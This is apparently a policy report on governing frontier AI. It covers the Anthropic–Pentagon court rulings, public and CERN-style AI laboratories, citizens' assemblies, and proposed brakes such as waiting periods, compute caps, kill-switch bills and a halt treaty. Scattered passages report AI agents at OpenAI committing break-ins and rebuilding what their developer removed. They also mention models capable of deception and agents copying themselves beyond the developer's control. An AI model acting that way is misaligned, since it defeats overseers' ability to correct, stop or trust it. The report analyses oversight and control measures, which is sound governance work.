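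Much of Judge Lin's reasoning depended on the government's conduct. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Officials first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but they stopped relying on that argument after Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had deployed it. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

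On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority decided that this could count as manipulation even if the company's motives were good. The majority acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

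Anthropic had also argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice did no harm, because the company later had a chance to object and lost.

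Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means and does not apply to a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to coerce American suppliers.

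The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Judge Lin's ruling rejects Hegseth's much broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The rulings' explanations of why the government acted are harder to reconcile, since Judge Lin found retaliation while the D.C. Circuit found only a disagreement over a contract.

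On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases make a rehearing plausible, but they do not show how often the court denies such requests.

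### Deference on national security

Judges often defer to officials on national security, meaning they give extra weight to officials' judgment. They have sound reasons to do so, since officials may have secret intelligence, understand military operations better than judges do, and are responsible if something goes wrong. Both courts accepted that the government deserved some deference, but they applied it very differently.

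The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk, while Judge Lin asked whether its officials really believed in the risk they described. In January, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the question helped justify the Pentagon's doubts about whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin emphasized that before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

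Judge Lin's question suits judges better. They may not be able to tell how likely a developer is to tamper with a future model, but they can compare officials' explanations with their emails and notice when a justification changes. They can also check whether officials gave notice and considered milder measures. This lets judges leave technical judgments to experts and still catch decisions that officials made for reasons other than the ones they gave.

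Judicial deference would help the government stop dangerous AI. If officials had good evidence that a model threatened national security, judges would be unlikely to block an order against it. But deference would also make it harder to overturn an order that punished a developer for its politics. It could also have helped June's export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 survive if Anthropic had challenged it in court.

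Congress can limit how much courts defer to the government through the wording of its laws. The older supply-chain law covers an "adversary," while the 2018 law covers "any person," and this difference helped the Pentagon win under the second after losing under the first. A law that gives an agency power over frontier models could expressly protect developers that openly refuse certain uses. Without that protection, a developer that wants military contracts has a strong reason to drop its restrictions before the government asks.

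## Publicly owned AI and citizens' assemblies

If the United States government had its own frontier models, it would not need to fight Anthropic over what Claude refuses to do. Under public ownership, officials would decide whether to train, use, release or withdraw a model, instead of supervising a company that makes those decisions. The public could also hold authority through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people selected by lot make some of the decisions.

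### Public computing and public models

The most modest kind of ownership is public computing. A government pays for AI chips and lets researchers, small companies and public bodies use them. The committee that allocates computing time can refuse a project it considers dangerous, or cut it off later. It has no say over a developer with its own data centers.

In July 2026, the European Union invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories," large computing centers for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The call is nominally worth €30 billion, but Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (2026) reported that only about €1 billion of this was firm and that the chips would still be American. The American government could therefore use export controls to restrict them. California's SB 53 provides for a public computing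 cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

Public computing could help the people who check AI developers. Stanger (2026) observes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that leading universities increasingly depend on frontier developers for computing power and research credits, and argues that universities therefore cannot govern those companies independently. Public chips would make a university less dependent on developers, although it would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

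A public laboratory also builds models for others to use. In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model whose weights anyone can download. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. The Swiss institutions set the project's aims and could cancel the next version, but they cannot withdraw this one because its weights are already public.

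Stanger would put public AI under local control, starting with libraries. Each library would run a small system that uses the library's own collections to answer questions and cites the source of every answer. The system's charter might last three years, and the library would then retire the system unless the board voted to renew the charter. Stopping the system would not require a vote, which is rare among arrangements for controlling AI. But the board would have no influence over the frontier models that companies build.

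The European Union's closest equivalent to a public laboratory is RAISE, a distributed network of researchers with €107 million in funding, as CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* explains. In *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complained that the strategy behind RAISE had too many goals. The think tank wanted the European Commission to choose whether Europe would give academics computing time, fund ambitious outside projects, or hire its own staff to build frontier AI.

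### Laboratories on the model of CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to more than 20 countries. They share the cost roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council that decides what the laboratory does. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a similar institution for AI. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argue that it should be a single research center with long-term public funding, not just a network of computers.

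The most detailed plan is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. The project would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computing power. There would be two boards of experts, but a board of member countries' representatives would have final control. The project's main mission would be to make AI trustworthy by pursuing several lines of research at once.

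CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A similar ban on military work at a public AI laboratory would reassure countries that fear an arms race, but requiring it to publish everything would be risky for frontier AI, because that would include model weights. The laboratory could publish its safety research and keep its weights secure, though outsiders would then find its work harder to check than CERN's.

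On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a nonprofit laboratory, with the Commission's support. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a place for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing power for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion. Private founding partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, have committed €800 million over five years.

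The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the laboratory could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, slightly more than California's threshold for a frontier model. It could train one such model a year if it ran no other experiments.

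The countries plan to set up the laboratory as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. In such a consortium, an assembly of members approves the budget and appoints the director, and the Commission can veto decisions about work that EU programs fund. So the members could stop a training run, and in some cases the Commission could too.

This kind of cooperation is slow. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a frontier AI initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In February, its funding, location and leadership were still undecided, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. The new laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

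### What it would cost to compete

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of economists, policymakers and computer scientists published in September, is skeptical that Europe should build its own frontier AI. It puts more emphasis on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would be so expensive. According to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026), the strategy estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, and warns that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice.

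| Plan or spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion, mostly over five years, plus computing time | About €0.2 billion |
| Stanger's first 100–150 local institutions | $1–1.5 billion over three years | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | €10–12 billion |
| Stanger's full federation | $50–75 billion over five years | $10–15 billion |
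| European attempt to reach the frontier | About €800 billion over three years | About €270 billion |
| Four largest American cloud companies' capital spending | About $725 billion in 2026 | $725 billion |

The last figure, from The Good Lobby, overstates what a public laboratory would have to match, because cloud companies build data centers for many customers. But a single frontier developer has committed to buying $250 billion of services from one cloud provider, according to Stanger. The estimate of €800 billion is more than 20 times the budget of about €35 billion for a CERN for AI, largely because the projects have different goals. The smaller budget could pay for a very good safety laboratory, but probably not for one that kept up with Anthropic or OpenAI, so its member countries would still depend on models they could not stop.

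The strategy aims to raise Europe's share of the world's AI data center capacity from about 5 percent now to 15 percent by 2030, according to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026). Foreign companies could own much of that capacity. Under what the strategy calls a "compute for access" deal, a European country would offer a developer land, electricity and fast permits. In return, the developer would promise European customers the same access to its models as customers at home, including early access to restricted models such as Mythos. A developer that broke its promise could lose its favorable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, the use of its chips.

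This would give Europe some of the benefits of ownership for far less money. It would not have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, because an American company must obey an American export-control order regardless of its contracts. Still, the threat to a developer's data centers might make it, and perhaps Washington, more reluctant to cut Europe off. The deal is about access, so a government would need a separate legal power to stop a dangerous training run in one of these data centers.

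### A single national project

In a national project, the government would merge the leading developers or direct them as one. Supporters mainly hope this would end the race among developers. The president would probably set the project's aims through the Defense or Energy Department, and could stop the project at any time. Congress could stop it by refusing to fund it.

Merging companies would avoid the expense of starting from nothing, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners of property it takes. Buying Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at the valuation Reuters reported before the company's listing. A government might therefore prefer to direct the companies through contracts and leave their shareholders in place.

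In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. No such public project existed by early December 2026. The closest was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began in November 2025. It connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI with them, but it leaves frontier development to companies.

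### Who controls the owner

Public ownership could shift concentrated power from a few companies to the executive branch. A president who ran the main AI laboratory, as well as the agencies that regulate and buy AI, would have more power over the technology than any chief executive has today. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and a judge could examine how the government responded. If the director of a national laboratory refused, the president could replace the director.

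Secrecy makes this worse, and Stanger already objects to the secrecy of the administration's process for reviewing frontier models. During the Manhattan Project, Congress paid for the bomb through vague items in the military budget, and only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. When Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending started asking about one of the project's plants in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded Truman to stop.

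One remedy is to share control among countries, so that no single leader can redirect the laboratory. The voting rule would strongly affect how easily members could block a major training run. If two-thirds of seven member countries had to approve each run, any three could block it, but if runs went ahead unless two-thirds voted to stop them, five would have to object. The country that hosts the data center could also seize it, which weakens shared control. The members could divide the encryption keys for the model's weights among several countries so that none could unlock a stored copy alone, but this would do less to protect a model already running.

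Legislatures can also release money in stages and make each payment depend on a safety report. This works only if they can track the spending. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU has no consistent way to identify its AI spending, and that the available information depends on whether the Commission, member states or bodies such as the European Investment Bank manage the funds. Private partners are providing most of the initial money for the European Future AI Initiative, so legislators' main influence there may come from the public computing time.

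A separate AI safety body could act faster than a budget committee. It should have its own budget and answer to someone other than the minister who wants the laboratory to succeed. The United States learned the value of this separation from nuclear power. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both jobs well, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

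Governments also need to apply the same law to their own laboratories as to private ones. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act might spare the European Future AI Initiative some of the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic face in Europe. A public laboratory can lose control of a model during testing just as a company can, so its good intentions are not a reason to exempt it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

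Citizens' assemblies would spread authority much further. Organizers invite a large number of people at random, then choose from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. Experts and advocates brief the members, who discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator and then vote on recommendations. Most people decline the invitation. When Britain's Parliament organized an assembly on climate change in 2020, it wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6 percent replied. Random selection therefore reduces the influence of people who already care strongly about an issue but does not remove it.

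Larger randomly selected assemblies reflect the public more reliably. Suppose that 55 percent of people would support a proposal if they heard the arguments. A majority of a random group of 100 would support it about 82 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a group of 447. Small assemblies are therefore better at finding broad agreement than at settling close questions. Requiring 60 or 70 percent support for recommendations would take account of this.

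An assembly of 447 people met online in Taiwan in 2024, after scammers flooded the internet with deepfake investment advertisements. According to Stanger, the Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited a demographically representative group by text-message lottery and asked them how online platforms should respond. Many participants initially wanted the law to make platforms reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the disadvantages. Almost nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government addressed some of these concerns in an anti-fraud law that made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose deepfakes.

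The change in opinion is the best evidence that deliberation did something an ordinary poll could not. The assembly's effect on the law is harder to judge, since a government facing a wave of scams would probably have acted anyway.

Anthropic tried a different method in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for an AI chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them, using a website where people could agree or disagree with a statement but not reply to it. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a document of principles for training a model. It trained one small model on this constitution and another on one its staff had written.

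The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version placed more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well in language and mathematics tests as the model trained on the other constitution, and was less biased in all nine social categories tested. Anthropic did not have to use any of the public's principles. In 2024, it added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

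### The People's AI Constitution Council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people, selected at random to represent the country. After a three-month briefing on AI, they would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by developers, research organizations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the federal testing body, would help prepare the briefing, analyze the submissions and test models trained on each constitution.

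Federal contracts could require developers to supply models trained on one of the three constitutions. A developer could turn down those contracts, or offer models with different constitutions to other customers. Frazier expects few developers to turn down such lucrative work, and expects large companies and nonprofits to come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

The Council would therefore have some authority over federal purchasing, but it could not stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or selling it to other customers. Its influence would also depend on the president, who directs federal agencies, unless Congress wrote the requirement into law. If Congress did, the Council could protect developers as well as restrain them. For example, the Pentagon would find it harder to call a company a security risk for training a model to refuse mass surveillance if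 the Council had approved a constitution with that rule.

The plan also gives CAISI much influence over what the members learn. CAISI would help decide which arguments they heard and which submissions looked dangerous. It could also call for a review between the Councils' regular decisions when AI capabilities changed. An administration that controlled CAISI could therefore steer the Council without overruling it. Outside experts who disagreed with one another would make a better briefing team. The members themselves should also be able to reopen a decision, because two years is a long time to keep a constitution that no longer works.

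### Opinions, authority and secrets

Citizens' assemblies have real power when someone commits in advance to act on their decisions. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and 66 percent of voters approved the change in 2018. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter," but the government weakened or rejected many of them.

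Companies' promises are even easier to break. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result bound the company only if 30 percent of them took part. In the last vote, in 2012, most voters opposed the changes, but fewer than 1 percent of users voted, so the result wasn't binding and Facebook went ahead. Its later Oversight Board, a panel of experts that reviews content decisions, has received more than $200 million. Stanger recounts that Mark Zuckerberg nevertheless rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting or warning the board.

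It is less clear whether ordinary people can handle the technical side of AI. They do not need to read code to decide how much risk is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, just as jurors can judge a surgeon without knowing how to operate. Frazier's members would also have an easier task because they would choose among finished constitutions instead of writing one. But they would have to rely on evaluators to determine whether a model follows its constitution.

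Secret evidence is a better reason for doubt, though courts offer a partial solution. Jurors in American criminal trials do not need security clearances, and under a 1980 law a judge can replace a classified document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can still get a fair trial. The judge sees the original, and often a defense lawyer with a clearance can too, and can argue that the summary is misleading. An assembly on AI would need similar advocates, with access to developers' secrets as well as the government's. Even then, it would need months to learn and deliberate, which is too slow for deciding whether to halt a particular training run, but it could decide beforehand which dangers justify a halt and how much evidence officials need to order one.

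## Brakes on development

A citizens' assembly could decide which dangers justify a halt, but someone would still have to design the brake. They would have to decide what it limits, what triggers it, who applies it, how outsiders check that developers comply, and who can release it. The question of release is easy to overlook, but the brake is only a promise if the developer can release it at any time, and it is permanent if nobody has the authority to release it.

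Most proposals use one of four kinds of brake, and some combine them.

| Brake | What it limits | Usual trigger | How outsiders could check it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model for a set time | The end of training | Records of which model did which work | Automatically |
| Input limit | Computing power for one training run or for all research | A run or company exceeds a set amount | Audits of chips and data centers | Lawmakers or companies raise the limit |
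| Research ban | A kind of work, such as letting AI design its successor | The start of that work, at any scale | Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers | Officials decide that the work is safe |
| Shutdown order | A particular model | An emergency | Tests of the public service; inspections for private copies | The order expires or officials lift it |

### Amodei's plan

The best-known plan is from Amodei, the head of an AI developer, who proposed in September 2026 to slow the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's. The steps could overlap. Amodei calls this pacing and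 stresses that it does not mean halting training.

Amodei thinks the pause that an open letter called for in 2023 made little sense at the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. They have plenty to study in today's models. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He also worries that in 6 to 12 months, agents that behaved like OpenAI's but were more capable could take over the entire internet.

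According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined legislation with two brakes. One would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The other would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, Reuters reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

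### What a waiting period does

Research can continue during a waiting period because the developer can keep using its previous model. Suppose the new model would let researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *W* days, they do work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays them by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model would make research 25 percent faster, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days and a 14-day wait by about three. If it would double the speed, the delays are 30 days and seven. The delay approaches the full length of the wait as the speedup grows. A waiting period therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and the most effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears.

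Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Over several generations of AI, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but different assumptions would have to lengthen the delays a great deal to reach the year or two Amodei wants.

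The wait would also give outsiders time to test a model before it shaped its successor. But METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models took nearly four months to appear, so even a 90-day wait might end before the testers published their findings.

Developers could weaken the rule without openly breaking it. A developer could improve its models in small steps and argue that none was significantly more capable than the one before, unless the law compared each model with the most recent one that had completed the waiting period. If the waiting period started only when training ended, a developer could use an unfinished version before then, so the law would have to cover unfinished versions too. It is harder to stop developers from describing ordinary research as safety work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

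### Anthropic's voluntary brakes

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. Amodei calls this an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times takes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 as a sign of pressure on developers from investors and rivals.

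The company also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and over 100 more are following. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

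These are real disadvantages in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic set the standard for resuming and will judge for itself whether it has met that standard. METR's staff inside the company might notice if pretraining began early, but they could not prevent it. While a training run is delayed, researchers can also improve the algorithms they will use in it, which could make up for some of the lost time.

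Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a slowdown, because no rival had yet used the six weeks to pull ahead.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators like to measure computing power because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can find. The usual rule sets a threshold for a single training run, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. In December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic could therefore have released some of its leading models without the report that the law requires for frontier models.

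backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centers. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ would need only about 2,900, which a company or government could hide far more easily. A reader replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, not all of them, and that the most capable may have used more. The reply weakens the case against thresholds but does not rescue California's figure, because a rule for frontier models should not miss any that advance the frontier.

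Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by three quarters each year. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ within two years to keep covering the same abilities. Training Apertus, Switzerland's public model, took about that much computing power. A threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model would therefore eventually cover many universities as well.

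In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting pretraining loss, which is a result of training, instead of an input. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, as if the model were guessing among five equally likely tokens.

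Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss can help forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, so a developer could often tell beforehand whether a planned run would cross a limit. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable in that stage unless the other measurements showed the improvement.

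A limit could also apply to a whole company. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a developer uses to make AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 percent to 19 percent and gives most of the freed computing power to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough and would use it to prepare stronger rules.

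To check compliance, the company would log every job on its chips, including the user, the model, the data and the hours. It would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had verified them. The same logs could be used to enforce a waiting period for new models, since they would show whether a model had done capabilities research before the period ended.

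In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that these basic checks would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a developer that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would be a serious violation, but the developer's use would still be far below 64 percent, so the cap could work even with imperfect auditing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors can check.

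Auditors would still need a definition of capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety work and product development, so that companies can use their remaining computing power to make AI safer and outsiders can keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. This is sensible for a cap, but it would discourage safety research that needs a lot of computing power and resembles ordinary training.

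### Bans on a kind of research

The recommendations that California Governor Newsom's office released on November 18 would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input." If a law used those words, a developer might avoid it by having one employee approve each step, even if that employee understood very little.

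A better rule would be based on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A regulator could cap that share. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and developers would have a reason to underrate AI's contribution if a high figure triggered a brake.

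AI can also accelerate research long before it leads most of it. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. A 50 percent ceiling might therefore take effect too late, and regulators would also need to monitor the speed of progress. That would be difficult without the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

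A much broader bill, proposed on September 23 by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

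Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some employees of leading developers, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

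A ban on precursor traits would let officials act before anyone had built superintelligence, while acting would still be useful. But some of the traits are already common. Amodei thinks a slowdown would be useful now partly because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable of significant deception. Read literally, the bill could ban products that millions of people use, although Casar says it would not pause all AI. Its pause also has no fixed end. A president who opposed the new department could prolong the pause by delaying the department's rules, and one who wanted AI to advance could end it by quickly issuing weak rules.

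### Emergency shutdown orders

A shutdown order applies to a particular model after something has gone wrong. On July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Throttling, which limits how much a model can do, may be the most useful of the three. Officials could order it on weaker evidence, because hospitals and businesses that relied on the model could keep working.

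Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario," defined as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Unlike SB 53's definition of losing control, this one doesn't seem to require that anyone be hurt. It would probably have covered the break-ins, but the department could have acted only if someone had told it about them. Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrive in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

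California's advisers recommend a similar power for the state. Companies would have to develop shutdown procedures, have them verified, and use them immediately if the state ordered a shutdown in an emergency. Verification matters because a switch that works on a public chatbot may not work on agents spread across a company's internal systems. A realistic drill would also have to check whether agents rebuild what the company has removed, as OpenAI's agents did.

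A brake on an open-weight model has to work before the weights are published. After that, a government could tell large cloud companies not to run the model, but people with their own chips could keep running it. A shutdown order would also not reach any copies that thieves or the model's own agents had moved to computers outside the developer's control.

### A treaty to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would stop the AI race worldwide. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitors many smaller ones. Apertus's training run used about six times the treaty's limit. The treaty would also ban research that advances superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.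 People could keep using existing AI systems, and the halt would last until development could safely resume.

Compliance would depend on tracking chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centers, would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Someone could secretly link several small clusters, so inspectors would also have to follow chip sales and look for unexplained electricity use.

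A server at a known location can help verify where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Amodei wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, all of which Mowshowitz supports. The Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. But location does not show what a chip is computing, so a treaty would also need logs or inspections inside data centers.

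In June, Anthropic called for "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI. According to Scientific American, its loose model was arms control for intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. A country that left an AI treaty could restart research immediately if it still had its chips and engineers.

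### Agreements between companies

Competition law is an obstacle to developers who want to slow down together without waiting for governments. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to delay their products looks much like a cartel. A safety motive may not make such a pact legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

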